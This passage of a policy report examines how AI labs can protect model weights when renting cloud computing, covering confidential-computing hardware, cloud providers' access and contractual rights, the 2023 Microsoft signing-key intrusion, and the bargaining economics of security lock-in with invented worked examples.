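Secure hardware protects large training runs least well. AWS connects hundreds of thousands of Trainium3 chips in a single cluster, and chips in such clusters constantly exchange parts of the model during training. Much of that traffic travels outside any single protected machine with eight GPUs, or even a rack with 72, so it needs another safeguard. Amazon has the broadest documented coverage, because its ban on operator access applies to machines used for training and its network for large training jobs encrypts all traffic between machines. But Amazon's system also has the least public evidence of protection inside the chip.

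Pattern Labs and Anthropic left training outside their design, but they noted two ways to secure it for models that need RAND's top security levels. A lab could train inside a protected area from the start. Or it could harden the training servers as well as it can, encrypt the finished weights and destroy every unencrypted copy, since any left over would be an easier target than the protected one. For now, the hardware is best suited to protecting the copies of a model that answer the public's questions. The SL5 draft's isolated network can't hold those copies, so confidential computing would fill a gap in that plan but couldn't replace it.

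### Who uses it so far

Much of what OpenAI asked for in 2024 is now on sale. GPUs can prove their identity, and customers can keep model weights encrypted until an approved machine requests the key. Apple, Google and Meta run private AI services on this kind of hardware, according to the post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. The AI developer Cohere sells a version called Model Vault Encrypted, which Cohere's *Security Model* says is meant to keep customers' prompts and answers from whoever operates the infrastructure. Google's and Cohere's systems are mainly meant to protect users' conversations. The same hardware can help protect weights, but only if the designer also encrypts them and controls their key.

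Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced that it runs its main models this way. The same post gave about a 70% chance that both would launch such a service by mid-2027. OpenAI has at least been recruiting for the work, with a job advertisement, *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, for someone to bring partners' hardware into line with its "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". Its hardware chief, Richard Ho, has also called for secure execution paths in CPUs and accelerators, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*. The advertisement and Ho's comments suggest that OpenAI still considered the available hardware incomplete.

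### Whether a lab can stop trusting its host

VentureBeat argued that rack-scale encryption lets customers verify a cloud cryptographically instead of relying on a contract. This is largely right about the threat from the cloud's own administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls every machine and network around the protected area, and the model weights should stay secret even then. If the hardware works as intended, a neocloud with NVIDIA's chips could offer the same protection against a bribed administrator as Microsoft does, because both would use the same GPUs and NVIDIA-signed firmware. That counts against the claim that security needs tie labs to large clouds, because a lab could give less weight to how carefully a supplier vets its administrators, which is one of the largest clouds' strengths.

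The customer must then trust the company that designed the chip. At Google's request, the security firm NCC Group spent 100 working days reviewing Google's system. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that whoever designs and builds the hardware can always add a hidden channel for taking data out. In principle, a customer could avoid this by having the chip calculate on encrypted numbers, or by splitting the work among several companies so that none sees all of it. But these methods have so far worked only for simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, and a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more calculation.

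On rented NVIDIA machines, the host and the chip designer are usually different companies, so a host that wanted the weights would have to defeat NVIDIA's hardware or get NVIDIA's help. With TPUs and Trainium, the same company designs the accelerator, controls the system that checks the software and runs the data center, so attestation means the host is vouching for itself. Google's servers check one another against Google's internal reference values. Google publishes fingerprints of the approved programs and plans to let outside experts inspect the attestations, but Anderson and colleagues still found it unavoidable that Google as a whole could expose the data if it chose to.

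Amazon has let outsiders examine more of its security than most. NCC Group reviewed Nitro in 2023 and supported Amazon's security claims. In 2026 Amazon added an isolation component backed by 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof, according to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026). The proof shows that the code keeps customers' machines apart, but customers still have to trust Amazon or its hardware to confirm that a given server runs this code. Wilson, an Amazon vice president, wrote on one slide that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust".

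How much this matters depends on the threat. A foreign intelligence service is more likely to recruit one administrator than to win over Google or Amazon as a company, and these systems are good at stopping one administrator. Anderson and colleagues judged that Google's system gives users a high level of protection against malicious insiders. A lab worried about spies could reasonably accept a host that vouches for itself, but the arrangement would be much less reassuring if the lab feared that the host, as a competitor, might want to study its model. OpenAI could avoid some of this problem by using Jalapeño, the chip it is designing with Broadcom, but it would then have to trust Broadcom with part of the work.

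Physical access is a bigger problem. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's design covers basic physical attacks, such as a device that records traffic between chips, but that sophisticated ones are out of scope. RAND wants the protected area to resist physical attack from SL4 upward, because a state may have the equipment and patience for it. The host's technicians can handle the machines for years, and someone could tamper with a server before it reaches the building. A lab facing a state therefore still needs its host to provide guards, escorts and supply-chain checks, which the large clouds have had longer than most neoclouds to build up. The hardware also can't stop a host from cutting the power or the network connection, which NVIDIA leaves out of scope.

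When a lab rents from several hosts, the least secure chip and data center set the level of protection for the whole model, as elsiejang1 explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. If the lab runs the same weights on Blackwell GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, a thief needs only one copy and can choose the easiest one to steal. The lab could insist on full protection inside the accelerator everywhere, but it would then have to turn down machines that lack it while competing for every chip it can get.

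## What a cloud provider can see, and what its own breaches expose

A lab that rents its computing has to trust its host much as it trusts a senior employee. The host works close to the weights every day, and the lab can't easily do without it. But their interests can conflict, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop models that compete with those of the labs they serve. The lab therefore has to plan for the host as a possible insider threat. The host has four kinds of access: its staff can get to the machines that hold the weights, its contract may entitle it to use the lab's technology, it receives business information such as the lab's revenue and plans for new computing, and the two companies may place engineers in each other's teams. Encryption that shuts out the host protects only against the first kind, because the lab grants the other three by agreement.

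### The people at the machines

Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, argued in late 2025 that a lab's weights can be no more secure than the companies that host them. His post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, concerned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which then listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers Anthropic aimed to withstand. Habryka pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Anthropic's models and would each gain from having a competitor's best model. With an executive's approval, a team at one of these companies could get almost unlimited physical access to the servers, and he doubted that Anthropic could stop such a team.

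Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applied the same protections in the cloud as everywhere else. When Habryka asked whether these would stop a host's own executives, Clinton pointed to the May 2025 policy change that excluded sophisticated insiders. The policy defined these as insiders who have access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Habryka had assumed that "insiders" meant Anthropic's staff, of whom perhaps 50 to 100 had that access. He estimated that the exclusion applied to 2,000 or 3,000 people if the word also covered cloud companies' staff.

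Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, had understood the exclusion to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He doubted that thousands of people at the cloud companies had such access, and he guessed that someone who could only log in to the same machine would find it hard to copy the weights. His point is fair, since a technician who can open a cabinet still has to get past the lab's software and any encryption. But, as Habryka said, the policy referred to access to the systems, and Karnofsky could not explain why. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy, an update that Williams and Freund call its most significant yet in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The argument over the promise is therefore mostly of historical interest, but it never established how many cloud employees could get at the weights.

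Habryka himself put the chance that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would consider attempting a theft worth the risk within the next year at about 6%. The entrepreneur Max Hodak thought even that far too high, because executives would face prison and the company would lose more than it could gain. Habryka replied that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests for a smaller gain. Hodak seems closer to right about the companies, but a foreign intelligence service that had recruited one technician wouldn't need an executive's approval.

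### Rights to the model itself

A cloud company may already have a legal right to much of what a thief would want to steal from an AI lab. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide documents about their partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), an FTC staff report on what they submitted, found that multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the lab's core technology, a term covering models, training methods and source code. In some cases the cloud company could also test the technology or sell products based on it.

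The report omits most of the names, so readers usually can't tell which company did what. But it covers only Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google, so "multiple" must include at least one of Anthropic's.

Some cloud companies evidently wanted to learn how to build such models themselves. According to the FTC, one saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Early plans for one partnership included sharing insights into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One of the five companies wrote about the risk of a cloud partner "cloning" a lab's research. The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Most of these passages describe what the companies could do or hoped to do, so they are weaker evidence of what the cloud companies did with the knowledge.

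The documents end in September 2024, and the best-known of these contracts has changed since. Microsoft (2025) wrote in January 2025 that it had rights to use OpenAI's intellectual property, including models and infrastructure, in its own products. That October, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms that treated finished models and research separately. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including the architecture, the weights, and the code for running and adjusting the models. Its rights to research, meaning OpenAI's confidential methods, would last until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. OpenAI counted models meant only for internal use as research, so Microsoft also had rights to unreleased models, which are often the ones a lab most wants to guard.

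The two companies amended the agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention the research methods, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's rights to them continue on the October terms.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models may matter more for security than where OpenAI rents its machines. Even if OpenAI moved all its computing out of Microsoft's data centers, Microsoft would still be entitled to run the models on its own servers. A spy who couldn't get into OpenAI's systems could try Microsoft's instead, for as long as Microsoft held a copy of the weights. Making the licence non-exclusive doesn't reduce this risk, and would increase it if OpenAI also licensed its weights to other companies.

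Microsoft also has more reason to study OpenAI's models than it did in 2024. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* reported in June 2026 that it was building its own frontier models. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told investors that the company had access to OpenAI's models until 2032 and planned to "fully exploit it", according to eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*. OpenAI sold Microsoft that right, so using it isn't a breach of trust. But a lab that has licensed its weights to a competitor can only limit by contract what that competitor does with them.

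When the FTC gathered its evidence, OpenAI described Microsoft as its only cloud provider. OpenAI has since added others. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, lists a 2025 deal to run services on Google's cloud and a 2026 deal under which Amazon sells OpenAI's platform for AI agents and supplies OpenAI with Trainium chips. HotHardware also lists Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave. OpenAI now has to consider the staff of at least five companies, although it doesn't have to store its most valuable model weights with all of them.

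### What a supplier learns by working with a lab

Even a cloud company with no right to a lab's weights learns a lot about the lab. The FTC found that at least one cloud company could see how many customers its partner served directly, and one tracked its partner's revenue weekly. In at least one case, the contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. One document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" showing what AI companies would need. Cloud companies use such information to decide where to build data centers and what to put in them.

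None of this information would let anyone run the model, but it would still interest an intelligence service, because an order for a new cluster suggests how large the next training run will be and roughly when it will start. The lab can hardly hide the order from the company that builds the cluster, but it can ask that company to restrict the information to a few people, and it can avoid explaining what the cluster is for.

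Model outputs are more sensitive. The FTC reported that at least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Guarded buildings and encrypted memory can't prevent this kind of distillation, because it happens by agreement.

The companies transferred know-how most directly by placing employees with their partners. In at least one partnership, employees could join teams at the other company, develop products and spend most of their working time there. One of the companies told the FTC that embedded employees were "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property. Another document described interest in having senior engineers and data scientists help speed up models, support training and study new architectures.

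A cloud provider's engineer embedded at a lab is hard to secure against, because guards and access rules are designed to keep secrets from people who don't need them, and this engineer's job is to learn them. Each company may assume that the other has vetted the engineer. No system can take back what the engineer remembers after going home. The lab can limit embedded staff to particular projects, but the narrower the project, the less they can help.

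Labs had good reasons to accept this. According to the FTC, they met regularly with their partners to resolve technical problems that were blocking their work, and received engineering help that an ordinary customer might have to pay extra for. A lab training on Amazon's or Google's own chips would struggle without help from the engineers who know those chips, and the engineers need to know something about a training run to tune it.

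How far the information travels inside a cloud company is less clear. When it published the study, the FTC listed as an open question how cloud companies share information among their cloud teams, their investment teams and the teams that build their own models. If a lab's plans pass from the cloud team to the model builders, the lab has informed a competitor as well as a supplier, possibly under the same contract. Such sharing affects commercial rivalry more than espionage, but it also gives a spy more people to recruit.

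### When the host sells the model

A lab can sell access to its model from servers it rents and runs itself, or let a cloud company sell the model on a platform such as Amazon's Bedrock. On rented servers, the lab decides which machines receive the weights and keeps its own record of who uses them. On Bedrock, Amazon does both, using a separate closed account for each developer's models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Amazon therefore has custody of that copy of the weights, and the lab has no access to the system running the model.

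The lab can't see customers' questions on Amazon Bedrock, so it can't watch for unusual patterns of use that might reveal someone distilling the model or looking for a way to break in. AWS looks for abuse on the lab's behalf. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for violations of AWS's rules and the model developer's. It also says that AWS may store or review questions and answers in certain limited circumstances, so AWS's policy of keeping operators away from customers' data has exceptions. These exceptions apply to customers' conversations and don't give AWS staff a right to copy the model's weights.

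A lab may also have little control over when the host receives a new model. The FTC found that in at least one partnership, the lab had to keep the models on its partner's platform as current as its own. That lab couldn't launch a new model and withhold it from the host for a few months to see how well the host protected the previous one.

The host can also see demand for all the models on its platform. At least one cloud company tracked how often customers chose its own models over other developers' and used the data in business decisions. The FTC noted that this affects every developer on such a platform, including those with no partnership. Microsoft's catalogue had nearly 1,700 models in May 2024. A smaller lab could therefore reveal to a competitor which kinds of model sell, and receive no investment or discounted computing in return.

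### The theft of Microsoft's signing key

A lab also has to worry about anyone who breaks into its cloud provider. The best public account of such a break-in is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a US government panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major cyber incidents. The intruders, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China, were after email.

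Storm-0558 got in with a stolen key. After a user logs in, Microsoft's mail service accepts a token in place of the password. The token is a digital pass that Microsoft's identity system has signed with a secret key, and anyone who has that key can forge tokens for any user it covers. The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the way Microsoft checked tokens made it work for organisations as well. Together, the key and the flaw let Storm-0558 open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

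It entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and ambassador to China. It had access to some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department detected the breach, which Microsoft had not noticed, through an alert that the department had written itself and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium licence. Microsoft then took about ten days to work out that someone was forging tokens.

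The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand, and after that process caused a major outage it stopped replacing them altogether. It had no alert for aging keys. It had also given network access to an engineer from a company it had bought, without noticing that Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's laptop. The group used that access in 2021 to look for documents about Microsoft's identity systems. Microsoft believes the two intrusions are connected but has produced no specific evidence, and by the end of the review it still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

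Microsoft also gave customers a wrong explanation. In September 2023 it wrote that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. A lab relying on that post would have believed for six months that its cloud provider had found and fixed the flaw.

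Microsoft cancelled the key, fixed the flaw, replaced other signing keys and improved its monitoring. In November 2023 it launched a broader programme, the Secure Future Initiative, and it changed its security leadership. Joyce (2024), a member of the board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen significant effort to replace outdated systems and improve basic security. But in January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that another group, which the US government attributes to Russian foreign intelligence, had got into its corporate email. Two months later it said the group had also reached some of its source code and internal systems.

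Neither intrusion is known to have reached a lab's weights, but similar ones could harm a lab in other ways. Many of a lab's secrets are in email and documents, so an intruder in its mail service could learn a good deal about how it trains models. The host's own mail may contain the revenue figures, chip plans and technical advice that the FTC described, so a spy could read about the lab without entering any system the lab controls. Requiring users to log in again every hour, one of Anthropic's published controls, offers little protection against an intruder who can sign a valid pass whenever one is needed. If the same failure affected the accounts that guard weights, the lab would be relying on its remaining layers of security, such as approval by a second person or a decryption key stored outside the host.

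A tenant may also depend on its cloud provider to learn that it has been breached. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and some of them mistook its warnings for spam. The State Department detected the intrusion itself because it had the right log and someone there had thought about what to look for. A lab can do the same, provided its contract includes the logs.

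### Whether a lab would do better alone

A hyperscaler with a mixed record may still defend itself far better than a company founded in 2015 or 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board's report gives this some support. Investigators link Storm-0558 to a 2009 campaign that broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google then rebuilt its identity system. It now records most of the passes it issues in a database, so a forged one would have no matching entry, and it replaces keys automatically where it can. Amazon gives each customer's users separate keys and requires each request to be signed for one specific action, so a stolen signature doesn't give access to everything. A young lab hasn't learned from an attack like the one on Google, and it would face the same opponents with a much smaller team.

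Yet Microsoft had been through the same years without making the same changes. The board found that it lacked controls the other major cloud companies had, so size and experience don't guarantee good security. Age can even be a handicap, because Microsoft had designed its consumer login system more than 20 years earlier, while a new lab has nothing that old to maintain. A big cloud company is also a more attractive target, since one successful attack may expose many customers. The reply is therefore more convincing for some hyperscalers than for others, and a lab choosing a host would want to know about that company's login system and keys, not just its size.

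Comparing a hyperscaler with a lab is also slightly the wrong comparison, because a lab that rents still has its own staff, laptops and accounts to protect. An attacker can go through the lab or through the host. If *a* is the chance of a theft through the lab in a given year and *b* the chance of one through the host, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

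As an illustration, if *a* is 10% and *b* is 2%, the total is 11.8%. If the lab moved into its own building and guarded it less well, so that *b* rose to 5%, the total would be 14.5%. The hyperscaler is safer, but most of the danger comes from the lab itself in both cases. If the lab instead put full copies of its weights with three hosts, each with a *b* of 2%, the total would be 15.3%, slightly worse than in the lab's own building. Real risks won't be independent and nobody knows the true numbers, but the example shows that a lab can lose the benefit of a good host by using several of them. Security may therefore be a reason to have fewer cloud partners, but not necessarily to choose the largest.

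Breach counts don't show which host is safest, because a company with poor monitoring might have missed a worse theft. The Cyber Safety Review Board could describe the Exchange intrusion in detail because one customer had paid for a log and used it well. The board's evidence also ends in early 2024, so it doesn't show how often intruders have got into Microsoft, Amazon or Google since. Its favourable descriptions of Google's and Amazon's systems come from meetings with those companies, not from attempts to break in.

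Some of the board's recommendations would produce better evidence. It wanted CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, to check every year which protections the major cloud companies used and to publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. It wanted companies to disclose all their vulnerabilities, including those that require no action from customers. It also wanted customers to receive, at no extra charge, records of all access to their business data, including access by the cloud company's staff. A lab could use these records to check how often its cloud provider's employees access its data, which published certificates don't show.

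Even so, these measures would cover only the cloud companies, not the labs or neoclouds. A proper comparison would need the same testers to attack a hyperscaler's cluster, a neocloud's and a lab's own, with the same budget and time for each. The testers would try to steal a dummy file as large as a real model and record how far they got and how long it took someone to notice. They would also need to try it with an employee's help, since a lab that rents has to worry about two companies' employees, while a lab that owns its building has to worry mainly about its own.

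## How a security requirement changes bargaining power

When a lab decides that a cloud company would guard its weights better than it could itself, its bargaining position is strongest before the security work begins, because several companies may want its business. Once the lab has fitted its security to one provider, leaving would mean repeating much of that work, and the provider knows this. Economists call it hold-up when a supplier demands better terms after a customer has made investments that are useful only with that supplier. A customer can do the same to a supplier that has built something only for it.

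### The printing press

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) give the standard account of the "hold up" problem in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, and credit the economist Victor Goldberg with an earlier analysis. In their example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and the remaining $4,000 just covers what the owner paid for it. Another publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can plead hard times and offer slightly more than $3,500. The owner does better to accept, even though this is almost $2,000 a day less than they agreed. If there were no other publisher nearby, the owner could only move the press, which would then be worth $1,000 a day, so the first publisher could push the price down to about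 $2,500.

The press's owner can also take advantage of the publisher. A newspaper has to come out tomorrow, so the owner can fake a breakdown and ask for more money. A contract offers less protection than it seems to, because the publisher would suffer while the court considered the case. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait for another printer, generally don't.

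None of this requires a monopoly in the usual sense, because even if many companies sell presses, only one press is already installed. *Transaction-Cost Economics* (Williamson, 1979) describes how a contract that attracts many bidders can quickly turn into a relationship between one buyer and one seller, each with no good substitute for the other. It includes people's skills among the investments that cause this. In one of its examples, a Hungarian factory imported a machine for blowing light bulbs and failed for a whole year to make a single flawless bulb with it, although an identical machine worked well in Germany. A lab that moved to another cloud could likewise rent the same chips but lose the people who knew how to run them securely.

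### Which security work a lab can take with it

Much of a lab's security work is useful only with one provider. Software has to check a machine's attestation before the machine may receive the weights, and the attestations for NVIDIA's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium machines cover different things. If the lab keeps its decryption keys in the host's key service, it has to write its access rules for that service. An audit of a hardened hall covers that hall's doors, network and repair staff, and is no evidence about another company's building. The lab's security team also has to learn to match its login records with the host's door logs.

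The cost of repeating this work elsewhere is a switching cost. Klemperer (2005) wrote in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* that such costs arise whenever a customer makes an investment specific to its current seller that it would have to duplicate for a new one. For a lab, they would include engineering time, new audits and the rent on two secure sites during the move. At the highest security level, the lab might also have to send the weights by courier and make sure no copy remained at the old site.

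Other security work is portable. A lab that rents NVIDIA GPUs from one cloud can check the same kind of attestation at another, and it can keep using a key service it runs on its own machines. Its staff vetting and its rules for who may use the weights don't depend on the host. A lab therefore has some control over its switching costs when it designs its security, but the choice that is cheaper at first may be harder to leave. For instance, the host's key service is convenient at first but leaves the lab with more to rebuild if it switches.

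### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose it would cost a lab $4 billion to secure a cluster on its own. A cloud company could do it for $1 billion per tenant, because it already has guards, vetted staff and suitable buildings. The lab would pay the cloud company a fee for security on top of the price of the computing.

If only one provider qualifies, the lab will pay at most $4 billion and the provider will accept no less than $1 billion. An agreement saves the two of them $3 billion, which they have to divide. With equal bargaining power, each gets half, so the fee in billions of dollars is

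1 + 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 2.5.

The lab saves $1.5 billion compared with doing the work alone, and the provider makes a profit of $1.5 billion. These figures assume that the two split the total gain of $3 billion equally. A lab in a hurry might have to let the provider take 80% of that gain, which would raise the fee to $3.4 billion.

Now suppose that a second, identical provider qualifies. If one asks for $2.5 billion, the other can offer $2.4 billion and still make a large profit. They can keep undercutting each other until the fee is close to $1 billion. Each provider can still do the work for $3 billion less than the lab could, but the lab now keeps nearly all of the saving. Even a less efficient second provider, such as a neocloud that could do the job for $1.6 billion, would hold the larger company's fee to about that amount.

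By the time the contract comes up for renewal, the lab has fitted its software, keys and audits to one provider, and moving would cost it $0.8 billion. With the rival's $1 billion fee, switching would cost $1.8 billion in total, so the incumbent can charge up to that much without losing the lab. If the lab and the incumbent split the $0.8 billion saved by not moving equally, the fee would be $1.4 billion.

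| Situation (invented numbers) | Lab's best alternative | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| One qualified provider | Secure the cluster alone for $4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Two identical providers, first contract | Hire the other for about $1 billion | About $1 billion |
| Two identical providers, renewal | Hire the other and move, for $1.8 billion | Up to $1.8 billion |
| One provider, but working alone costs $10 billion | Secure the cluster alone for $10 billion | $5.5 billion |
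| Two identical providers, but working alone costs $10 billion | Hire the other for about $1 billion | About $1 billion |
| Two identical providers, renewal, but moving costs $3 billion | Hire the other and move, for $4 billion | Up to $4 billion |

The number of qualified providers and the cost of moving matter more here than the provider's cost advantage alone. With two qualified providers, the first fee is about $1 billion whether the lab's own cost would be $4 billion or $10 billion. The cost advantage sets the fee only when one provider qualifies. High moving costs can undo the benefit of competition. If moving would cost the lab $3 billion, its renewal fee could be $4 billion, as much as it would originally have paid to do everything itself.

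Microsoft, Amazon and Google may well be able to guard a cluster for much less than a lab could. But if all three have that advantage, they have to compete with one another for the lab's business, at least when it first chooses a provider.

### Paying for lock-in in advance

Lock-in need not increase the total the lab pays. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of research on switching costs, describes a simple model in which sellers know they will be able to overcharge at renewal, so they compete for the first contract by lowering its price. In the example, each provider would cut its first fee by the $0.8 billion it expected to gain later. The lab would pay $0.2 billion for the first contract and $1.8 billion for the second, a total of $2 billion, which is what it would have paid if moving were free.

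The discount depends on competition for the first contract, so a lab with only one qualified provider can't count on it. It also depends on the provider passing its expected gain on to the lab rather than spending it elsewhere, such as on marketing. Klemperer wrote that switching costs raise sellers' profits in most theoretical models, but that there was little convincing evidence from real markets.

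Poor quality can also hurt a locked-in customer. Farrell and Klemperer point out that fixing the price doesn't solve the problem if the two sides can't easily specify future quality in a contract. Security is particularly vulnerable because a lab may not notice a smaller night patrol or firmware updates that take a month longer, whereas it notices at once if its chips arrive late or run slowly. A provider that agreed to a $1 billion fee but spent only $0.7 billion on the work would gain as much as if it had raised the price by $0.3 billion, and the lab might find out only after a theft.

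### When the lab can't go without

In the example so far, the lab has to secure its cluster. A lab that is free to accept weaker security would pay at most what it thinks the protection is worth. Suppose that is $2 billion. Splitting the gain equally with a single provider gives a fee of 1 + 0.5 × (2 − 1) = $1.5 billion. If a law then requires the protection, the lab can no longer threaten to do without it, and the fee rises by $1 billion to $2.5 billion for the same service.

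A lab that publicly promises to reach a certain security level by a certain date also weakens its bargaining position, because the cloud provider knows the deadline. Anthropic's refusal to commit unilaterally to roughly SL4 therefore preserves some of its bargaining power. Before a government requirement takes effect, the government could help more cloud companies qualify. Otherwise the requirement would give bargaining power to the few that already do, and would itself create some of labs' dependence on large clouds.

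### Two percent of the bill

Security is a small part of what a lab buys from a cloud company. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The hypothetical fee of $2.5 billion is about 2% of that.

A small difference in the price of computing could outweigh what a lab saves on security by using a qualified provider. Suppose another company offered the same computing for 5% less but had no state-grade security. The lab would pay $104.5 billion for the computing and $4 billion to secure the cluster itself, for a total of $108.5 billion, compared with $112.5 billion at the qualified provider. The other company would be cheaper even though the lab would be securing the cluster in the most expensive way. If costs are anything like this, a lab would choose its supplier for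 the chips and the price, and arrange the security afterwards.

The result depends on how many sites the lab has to secure. A commitment of $110 billion might pay for several clusters. If there were five, and each needed the same work from scratch, security would cost $12.5 billion with the qualified provider and $20 billion without it, making the qualified provider $2 billion cheaper overall. The lab would probably get better at the work and spend less on securing the fifth cluster than the first, so assuming equal costs favours the qualified provider.

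Delay could cost the lab more than construction. The lab may be able to secure a cluster for $4 billion, but lose another $16 billion in business during the two years the work takes. Its alternative to the one qualified provider would then cost $20 billion, and an equal split would give a fee of 1 + 0.5 × (20 − 1) = $10.5 billion, nearly a tenth of the commitment. The lab would be like the newspaper publisher, who can't wait for another press. Because facilities, hardware and vetted staff take years to prepare, security seems more likely to decide the lab's choice through delay than through the fee itself.

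Security could also decide which provider a lab chooses if it were a condition of doing business. A government customer may exclude any host without accreditation, however cheap its machines are. A qualified provider with no free capacity would be no help to the lab, so the lab can have fewer options than the number of qualified providers suggests. When only one qualified provider has room, it can raise the price of computing instead of charging a high fee for security. A 2% increase on $110 billion of computing would bring in $2.2 billion, which a lab that compared only security fees would miss.

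If two cloud providers' offers are otherwise nearly equal, security could decide which one a lab chooses. This is weak evidence that the lab depends on that provider, because it would lose little by choosing the other.

### What the lab brings to the table

The cloud companies also need the labs. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of the backlog (revenue that customers have promised but the provider has not yet earned) that AWS reported at the end of September 2026. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together accounted for roughly half of the $2 trillion in backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits 200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. Google's parent, Alphabet, also wants Anthropic to do well because it is investing up to $40 billion in the company, according to Idaho Business Review's *Anthropic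 commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026).

These shares overstate the labs' power when chips are scarce. If a lab leaves, the provider loses only the difference between what the lab would have paid and what the next customer will pay. That difference may be small for ordinary capacity in a shortage. It is much larger for a hardened hall with shielded racks and interlocking doors, because few other customers would pay extra for those features. A provider that builds such a hall is in the press owner's position, and the lab could threaten to leave unless the provider lowered its fee.

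A sensible provider will therefore ask for a long commitment before it builds. The lab can ask for something in return, but it has to do so before signing. Anthropic's planned spending rests largely on deals it can't cancel, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. But its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If a theft at a host drove those customers away, Anthropic could still owe that host the full amount.

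The most useful security terms would make it easier for a lab to leave its host or to detect poor quality. The lab could ask for access to the host's logs, the right to inspect the site with little warning, and help with moving if it leaves. It could ask the host to build to a published standard, so that another company could take over the work. It could also write the security duties into the contract so that a serious failure would count as a breach and release the lab from its commitment. Sean reports that Anthropic can cancel its Amazon deal only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it. Under a clause like that, the definition of a breach might matter more than the fee.

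But no contract can anticipate ten years of new attacks. Klein and colleagues describe how General Motors agreed in 1919 to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. The contract also capped the price at what others paid and provided for arbitration. Demand then grew far faster than either company had expected, and General Motors came to consider the price much too high. Fisher also refused to build its plants next to General Motors' own. General Motors found the arrangement intolerable by 1924 and completed a merger with Fisher in 1926. A security contract that ran until 2036 could similarly go out of date, so a lab would want it to specify who decides when the standard has to rise and who pays for the extra work.

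The prospect of future business can protect the lab where the contract doesn't. A provider that hopes to host the lab's next cluster has a reason not to neglect the current one, and other labs may hear how it behaves. But this protection works only if the lab can detect neglect, and it weakens as the relationship nears its end. It is also less reliable when the provider sells its own models, because the provider may gain from foreclosure (refusing or degrading service to a competitor).

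A lab can also keep another provider ready. Klein and colleagues expected companies that feared hold-up to pay for standby facilities that would otherwise not be worth having. In the example, if the incumbent would otherwise charge the maximum, a lab could spend up to $0.6 billion to cut its moving costs from $0.8 billion to $0.2 billion without ending up worse off. New suppliers keep appearing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* that Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion deal in August 2026 with Volta, a newly launched cloud company. Volta adds to the competition to supply chips, but it would count as a second provider in the example only if it could also meet the security standard.

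Keeping several providers ready conflicts with the security argument for storing the weights with few hosts. The lab can avoid much of this conflict by preparing a second site without sending the weights there. It could have the building audited, test the key system with a dummy file and train a small team to run it. Its current provider would then know that the lab could leave, and the second site would hold no weights to steal.

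## What labs' contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and Google show

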